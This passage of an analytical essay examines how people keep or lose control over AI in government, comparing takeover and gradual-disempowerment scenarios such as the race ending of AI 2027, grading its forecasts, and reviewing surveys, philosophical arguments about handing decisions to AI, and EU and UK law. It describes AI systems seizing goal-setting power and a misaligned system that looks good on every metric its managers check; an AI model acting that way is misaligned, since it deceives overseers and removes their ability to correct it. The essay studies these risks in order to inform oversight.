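The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes long-term technology, described another way to keep control in *AI Pathways* (2025). In its "Tool AI" path to 2035, developers build powerful systems but limit how far they can act by themselves, and people continue to make the decisions. People would not need to trust an autonomous system, but companies would have to give up the time that autonomous agents save. Claude Code has moved in the opposite direction, working for longer without asking permission.

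### Comparing the endings

| Scenario | Starting point | Turning point | Who sets the goals at the end | Can people go back? | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | AI pursues measurable targets | Possibly none that anyone notices | Nobody, or influence-seeking AI | Less and less, then no | Drift |
| *AI 2027*, race | A suspect AI runs a company's research | 6–4 vote to continue | Agent-5 | No | Drift |
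| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The same | 6–4 vote to stop | A committee, or later the public | Only if the committee gives up power | Control by a few, or people keep control |
| Sahoo | AGI directs officials' attention | Expertise falls too low to rebuild | AGI with outdated values | No, without a redesign in time | Drift |
| *AI 2040* | A race towards superintelligence | A verified US–China deal | People, at least until 2040 | Yes, by design | People keep control |

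The race ending counts as drift because people hand power to a system that doesn't serve them, even though Agent-5 has a plan. None of these stories ends in a lasting mixture of human and algorithmic control, which seemed the more likely path judging by past handovers such as federal sentencing. Its absence may reflect what makes a good story more than what is likely to happen. An account in which courts and agencies keep moving the boundary back and forth for two hundred years has no natural ending, and few people would read it.

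The scenarios treat formal authority as a poor warning sign, but they differ in how long people have to respond. *AI 2027* allows a few months between the first serious evidence and the point of no return, while Sahoo allows a couple of decades. A plan that relied on courts or elections might work on Sahoo's timeline but would be hopeless on that of *AI 2027*.

### *AI 2027* against events

Most scenarios are too vague to check, but *AI 2027* included numbers. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026), and in July they revised this to "more like 75%".

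Such a ratio delays the story's events. The story was published in April 2025, and its 2027 begins about 21 months later and ends about 33 months later. At 65% of the pace, that year's events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

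The average hides large differences:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
- The length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.
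- The top American companies were at most about two months apart, while the scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead.

The choice of average also matters. The mean over individual predictions is 75%, but seven of the fifteen concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories. That seems reasonable, although they were assessing their own predictions. The coding score may make the scenario look less accurate than it was. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 found that at least 82 of its 500 problems had tests that reject correct solutions, so 85% may have been close to the highest score a model could legitimately get.

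Revenue and valuation appear to have kept diverging relative to the scenario, with revenue higher and valuation lower. In the scenario, the leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, while Bloomberg reported that the company was raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

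These grades cover technical and commercial progress. They don't test the story's politics, most of which happens in 2027 and later, and a forecaster can be right about computing power but wrong about how a president would react. They also don't test whether AI systems will develop aims of their own. One reader commented on a later copy of the grading post that "aligned" is still "a claim, not a measurement", so nobody can grade the predictions about AI aims until something goes seriously wrong.

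OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are the closest real parallel to the committee's vote, but they don't match either ending well. OpenAI paused without a government committee and later resumed much of the work. The scenario could still be too optimistic about the politics, because the gap between companies is narrow. A vote to slow down would be harder to win if OpenBrain's rival were two weeks behind instead of two months.

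### When experts expect AGI

The authors have repeatedly changed their forecast dates. Around January 2026, they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and set 2034 as their horizon for superintelligence, according to the Irish Examiner. They have since shortened their timelines again.

Other experts expect a longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI a $0.8\times0.5=40\%$ chance of arriving by 2050.

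Part of the gap comes from definitions. The survey counted AI as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over most of a benefits office long before it met that standard, so 2050 is not a forecast of when officials might lose real authority. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

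People can predict the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores. But it adds that someone can expect AGI late because they doubt that benchmarks measure the right thing, and Lifland differs from some other forecasters on this point. Records of AI doing whole jobs might settle this disagreement, but higher scores on those benchmarks won't.

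For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether, by 2035, designers would build AI systems that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

That is close to an even split, but Pew and Elon chose whom to invite and the invitees chose whether to respond, so there is no valid margin of error for experts in general. The question was also about decisions in a person's own life, and someone might expect to keep control of their phone but lose any say over their benefits, or the reverse. Elon's later survey of about 300 experts, *Being Human in 2035* (2025), found that more of them expected AI to harm people's sense of agency than to improve it. This sample wasn't random either, and a sense of agency can differ from actual control,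 as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where officials feel more capable than ever even as they lose control.

### What the public wants

In 2021 IE University in Spain asked people how they would feel about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of people in Britain were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were opposed.

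The question behind the headline figure combines two proposals, so a yes is not clear support for algocracy. Someone who wants fewer politicians has a reason to say yes, whatever they think of algorithms. In 2019 the same university asked Europeans whether they would let AI make important decisions about running their country, and only about 25% were in favour. The two surveys took place two years apart and covered different countries, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, but it is a more likely explanation than a doubling of support for algocracy in that time.

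The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public participation in technology, runs repeated online surveys called Global Dialogues in dozens of countries. Participants have tended to report more trust in their AI chatbots than in their elected representatives. However, they are recruited online and probably use AI more than most people do. People who trust a chatbot for advice also may not want it to set taxes.

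Random samples give a better picture of a whole population. The Pew Research Center recruits its American panel by randomly selecting home addresses. It surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). About 60% said that AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, but 70% accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims. About 60% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

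These answers are consistent if people distinguish between the stages of a decision. Searching for fraud is part of choosing evidence, and most Americans seem willing to let software help with that. The question didn't cover whether the software could also stop a payment or demand money back. Robodebt also searched for incorrect benefit claims, and its victims objected mainly to what happened after the search. A government that cited the 70% as support for a fully automated system would greatly overstate what people had agreed to.

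Questions about the speed of AI development have a similar problem, since nearly everyone favors safety when they don't have to give anything up for it. A 2025 Gallup survey, also based on a random sample of Americans, included a trade-off. About 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI quickly even if that means fewer rules. This suggests that a slowdown like the one in *AI 2040* could find support. But the question didn't mention rivalry with China, which the leaders in *AI 2027* give as their reason for carrying on, so a fair test would include it.

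Pollsters could measure the effect of wording by randomly dividing one sample into three groups. The first would answer IE University's question about giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. The second would hear the same proposal without any cut in the number of politicians, and the third would be told that voters could remove the algorithm at the next election. If support rose sharply in the third group, that would suggest people object less to software making decisions than to being unable to remove it.

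## Whether people should keep the final say, and the laws that require it

Some philosophers and lawyers think that being able to vote an algorithm out isn't enough, though it might satisfy many people. They argue that people bound by a public decision should also be able to understand how officials reached it and take part in making it. Others think this would mean accepting worse decisions just to keep a person in charge.

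### Danaher's argument

Danaher begins with legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to impose its decisions on people. Some accounts base legitimacy only on results, and others only on procedure. Danaher counts both, because judging by results alone could justify abusing witnesses to get accurate evidence, while judging by procedure alone could justify a respectful process that predictably ends badly.

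He then argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces their chances of doing either. He models this argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund thinks that even if a group of experts reliably made better decisions, they would lack authority over people who couldn't follow their reasons. When decisions rely on algorithms, even the experts may be unable to follow the reasons.

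Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to whichever shelf has room. This wastes less space, and everyone understands the purpose, but workers can't find anything without the software. He fears that public decisions could come to depend on software in the same way, as officials adopt one system after another for good reasons.

The hardest part of the argument is how much people need to understand. Danaher says people must be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax system uses to pick out likely evaders, not just know that it does so, though they needn't understand every detail. A tenant claiming Housing Benefit, for example, would need to know that her savings had raised her risk score, and be able to dispute that. Danaher thinks this will usually be difficult, because companies and governments keep their methods secret, machine learning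 produces rules that nobody wrote, and each program depends on many others.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court imposed a similar standard on elections in 2009. It ruled that the voting computers used in the 2005 general election were unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of a count without technical expertise. Germany then went back to paper ballots. But elections are an unusually easy case, since almost anyone can count ballots. People accept decisions about medicines and bridges that they can't follow, because they trust experts. Danaher answers that this is a compromise we should overcome if we can, and that data mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. His answer doesn't explain why the compromise would be acceptable for medicines but not for benefits.

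Danaher doesn't recommend getting rid of the algorithms. Tax agencies are short of staff, and software can find evasion they would miss, recovering money that pays for public services. He also considers the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that software could be fairer than officials, whose unconscious biases tend to favour the privileged. He doesn't endorse this argument, because programmers can build the same biases into software. The Dutch childcare model, for example, used applicants' nationality.

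### Four ways to keep people involved

Danaher considers four ways to keep the algorithms without excluding people. The most familiar is human review, in which an official or a court can examine and overrule the result. He objects that review fails if nobody can understand the system. If only specialists can, citizens and judges have to trust the specialists, which replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts. The experiments on oversight also found that reviewers often miss errors even in simple cases.

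Another possibility is to improve people's minds with drugs or implants, which Danaher had proposed in 2013 as a way to make public decisions more legitimate. In the later paper he concludes that this wouldn't be enough. Raising everyone to the level of today's most capable people might close the gap between citizens and experts, but neither group would understand a system that draws on billions of pieces of data.

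Some writers put their hopes in "sousveillance", in which citizens use cameras and other devices to watch the authorities. A claimant could use a recording to prove what an official told her, but not to find out why the software flagged her claim.

Finally, each person could have their own AI to help them understand the systems that affect them. Danaher doubts this too. Organisations with large datasets would benefit more than individuals, and most people would depend on others to build their assistants. He also notes that in chess, strong players could be worse partners for a computer than weaker ones, because they overruled it too often. If the best partner is the one who defers, the partnership might speed up the loss of control. Danaher also considers merging people's minds with machines, but calls this highly speculative and wonders whether there would still be separate individuals with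 a right to take part.

When Danaher wrote this in 2016, personal AI assistants could do little of this work. Today a tenant can show a chatbot her decision letter and ask whether the council has made a mistake. The chatbot has no access to the council's risk model unless the council discloses it, so she may still not understand the score. But it might detect that the council counted her pension twice, and it could help her write an appeal. The fourth option therefore seems more useful for contesting decisions than for understanding them.

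Danaher thinks the most workable solution may be to legally allow only systems that experts can review, and to use enhancement or AI assistance to bring more people up to the experts' level. He doubts this would arrive in time.

### The case for handing over

Davidson takes nearly the opposite view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He says it "could be a grave mistake" not to hand control to aligned AI, because people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could do better on all three counts. Handing over control might even increase people's effective control, because more of what they wanted would happen. Insisting on human decision-makers might then be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Davidson cares about whether the decisions are good for people or are what people would have wanted. He suggests that if people found it hard to oversee the state's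 AI, each of them could have an AI that represented their political interests.

The comparison with a child has a weakness, because children grow up and take over their own decisions, while a permanent handover would keep adults under guardianship for life. Davidson could answer that aligned AI would return control if people wanted it back, but an AI can be aligned with the wrong people. Benefits software, for example, might do exactly what a ministry wants, even if the ministry wants to save money at claimants' expense.

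Davidson's argument also applies only once there is strong evidence of deep alignment. Nobody has that yet. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote in November 2026 that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. Even some people who build such systems oppose a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same month that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

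How strong the evidence needs to be depends on whether people can change their minds. Suppose a benefits office would make 5,000 fewer mistakes a year with a well-aligned system and 50,000 more with a badly aligned one. If it can never take the decisions back, the handover reduces the expected number of mistakes only if the chance of bad alignment is below about 9%. Now suppose the office would notice a bad system and drop it after one year, but would keep a good one for 30 years. If $q$ is the chance of bad alignment, the handover reduces expected mistakes when

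$$(1-q)\times 30\times 5{,}000 > q\times 50{,}000,$$

which holds for any $q$ below 75%. A reversible handover can therefore be reasonable on much weaker evidence than a permanent one. The difficulty is the assumption that the office would notice, because a badly aligned system might look good on every measure that managers check.

### Contest and resistance

*The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, a 2025 essay in The Regulatory Review by the law professor Michael Livermore, gives a reason for keeping people in government that would apply even if the software were excellent. Livermore thinks a liberal democracy depends partly on officials failing to carry out the wishes of whoever is in charge faithfully, though economists usually assume that they should. Officials argue with their superiors, demand reasons and delay decisions they oppose, and judges block orders. This slows government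 down, but it also makes government power harder for a few people to misuse.

Livermore reserves "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms support institutions that people still run. In an "algoarchy", people can no longer resist orders at any point between the top and the citizen. Isolated workers who click "approve" don't prevent this, because their control is only formal. The officer with 150 proposals in her queue would be one of these workers. Livermore would want her to be able to discuss a doubtful case with colleagues, object to the target and refuse to sign.

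He thinks even Albania's plan to automate procurement has a political side. An official who gives a contract to a relative is corrupt, but contracts can also help a new community gain a place in politics. An algorithm that removes the first kind of favour might also remove the second. This example is risky because corrupt officials could describe their own favours in the same way.

Friction protects bad practices as well as good ones. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, officials across the South obstructed it for years. Livermore's claim holds only if friction stops more harmful decisions than useful ones, and he supports this with examples but no measurements. He also says an algorithm will always "salute sharply" and obey, but developers can train AI to refuse some orders. Trained refusals would protect people less than refusals by many independent officials,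 because whoever controls the training could remove them from every copy at once.

The other two positions also lack the evidence they need. Danaher has to explain how many worse decisions people should accept to be able to understand them. Davidson needs a way to show, before people hand over control, that an AI serves the people it governs and will continue to. His argument and Livermore's conflict less than they seem to, because a society could let AI decide individual benefit claims while people kept debating the rules and could still overturn them.

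### European law and the word "solely"

Most existing law follows the first of Danaher's four options, human review. Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when a law allows the decision and provides safeguards. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

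A company can avoid these rules if a person takes enough part in the decision, and a case against Uber shows how little might count. Several drivers sued after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's claim that employees had investigated, so Article 22 did not apply. An appeal court reversed this in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. By then, nominal human involvement had kept the drivers outside the strictest rules for two years, and most people who lose their income can't spend that long in court.

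In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court considered who had real authority as well as who formally decided. But a borrower still has to show how heavily the lender relied on the score, and the lender holds most of the evidence.

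In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles behind her credit assessment, and that a complex formula would not be enough. This is close to the level of understanding Danaher demands.

Regulators have imposed some fines, though they are small for large companies. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024, both times partly for how its software managed couriers. The second fine suggests that the first had not solved the problem. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 after it rejected credit card applications automatically and failed to explain the rejections properly. Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing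 to give drivers all the information that the 2023 ruling required.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses token oversight more directly. It covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits, even if a person makes the final decision. Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

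This is a better rule than one that only requires a person to take part, but it sets no standard for how many wrong proposals an overseer has to catch. An agency could supply a manual, a training course and a stop button, and still give its officers too little time to use them.

Nobody has had to comply with Article 14 yet, so courts have no record of enforcing it. The requirements for benefits and similar uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported.

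### The British rules

Britain used to prohibit most significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions like the EU's. It now generally permits them and regulates them afterwards, though it keeps tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that since 5 February 2026 Article 22C of the UK GDPR has given people affected by such decisions the right to receive information about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

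Article 22C doesn't cover decisions with "meaningful human involvement", even if AI strongly influenced them. Suppose the officer with 150 proposals spends three minutes on each over a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The tenant loses her rights under Article 22C if three minutes counts as meaningful. She keeps them if it doesn't, but she can't easily find out how long the officer spent on her case. An organisation therefore has a legal reason to add an officer to the process even if the officer changes nothing. In Housing Benefit the loss would be limited, because the tenant can still appeal to a tribunal. Someone rejected for a flat by a letting agency usually has no comparable protection.

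Huq argues that officials' duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide could fill part of this gap. The duty dates from 1976, when the Education Secretary ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to abolish its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time without its teachers' help. The House of Lords ruled against him because he should have asked whether the council was acting unreasonably, and he hadn't found out whether it could manage without the teachers. Huq thinks that an official who relies heavily on AI should also have to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

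In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully, partly because it never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, as equality law required. The force pointed out that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it, but the judges held that this didn't excuse it from checking the software.

The duty to inquire is weaker than it sounds. Under the current test, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this is strict enough for AI. Huq believes it is, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it is for the authority to know nothing about it. On that reasoning, an agency that never tested its software might fail, but an agency with one favourable test would probably pass.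 The claimant would also have to go to court, normally within three months, which few people would do over a small benefit payment.

### Promises between governments

Governments have been most willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). This was the first time the two countries had said so, Biden's national security adviser told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

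The promise covers only the choice itself. Software could still detect an apparent attack, estimate how likely it was to be real and list the possible responses, leaving the president a few minutes to pick one. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. They may have objected to something other than human control, since the resolution also includes the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons. In October 2026 India, another nuclear power, endorsed the narrower principle at the UN that humans should decide whether to use these weapons (News India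 Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi apparently agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions beyond those about nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. It is also unclear what "major" and "involved" mean. For example, a general who approves a hundred targets without checking any of them could count as involved. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. In the same report, the analyst Ilaria Mazzocco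 says that neither country has much reason to restrict itself if it doubts that the other will. The two insurers in the oversight game have the same problem.

Talks on autonomous weapons made slightly more formal progress. On 21 November governments agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and any one country can block a treaty because the talks work by consensus (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Two weeks later, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear states had boycotted the meeting (The Straits Times'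 *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*).

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a much broader principle on 30 November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he says that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its four aims are that:

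- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Under the first aim, people could let AI make most decisions as long as they could detect failures and intervene. That makes the proposal more realistic than the slogan suggests, but a government could also automate most of its work and still claim to comply. Agreement will be difficult in any case. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham's position with Trump's, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

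### Designs that let people change course

A government that wants to be able to reverse a delegation can, for example, give the system an expiry date from the start, so that it ends unless somebody acts to keep it. By contrast, the House apportionment formula lasts partly because it stays in force when Congress does nothing.

The best evidence on expiry dates comes from laws unrelated to AI. In 2001 Congress put an expiry date on parts of the Patriot Act, including a section that the government later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed that section several times. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, Congress renewed the section again but ended the bulk collection. The section lapsed in 2020 because the House and Senate couldn't agree on a text. The expiry date gave opponents regular chances to demand changes, but they won little until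 Snowden's disclosures gave them enough support.

Ending a system is much easier if people can still do the work, as with federal sentencing. Most Dutch voters used voting computers until campaigners showed in 2006 how easily someone could tamper with them. By 2008 the Netherlands had returned to paper ballots and red pencils. The change was fairly simple, as in Germany, because polling staff can learn to count paper ballots in an evening. Assessing a benefit claim takes far longer to learn, so a benefits office would have to keep some people in practice.

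Suppose an office needs 100 assessors to do everything by hand, but keeps only five, who decide a random 5% of claims without the software. If each assessor can train three others in three months, the office will have 20 assessors after three months, 80 after six and more than enough after nine. Until then it would have to put the most urgent claims first. Without the original five, it would have nobody to do the training. An office might need to work by hand even if it never wanted to give up its software. A cyberattack forced some services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline in November 2026, according to The Straits Times. The office would also have to rehearse, since an untested plan may depend on records that only the software can open.

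Someone independent could also have the power to suspend a system. In February 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to find likely benefit fraud, because it violated the right to private life. The government did not appeal. By contrast, the tribunal rulings against Robodebt cancelled only one debt at a time. The power to stop a whole system seems much more valuable than the power to correct single decisions. Albania's Constitutional Court wants public bodies to have this power, but an agency that depends on its software has reasons not to use it.

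There is less evidence for letting the public choose a system's goals. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this with a food charity in Pittsburgh (*WeBuildAI*, 2019). Donors, volunteers, staff and organisations that received food each helped build a model of their own priorities, and the models then voted on where each donation should go. The researchers found that this made both the process and the distribution fairer. But these people already shared a purpose, and nobody stood to lose their income. When people know who will gain from a choice, they may choose for that reason, as Congress did in 1941 when it picked an apportionment formula along party lines. A public vote on an algorithm's goals might work better if people had to choose the measure of success before anyone calculated its effects.

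Expiry dates and court orders have the longest track records, but no one has tried either on software that does nearly all of an agency's work. Both also depend on staff being able to do that work by hand. If switching off the software would leave thousands of tenants without money for rent, legislators will renew it and judges will hesitate to suspend it, even if it performs badly.
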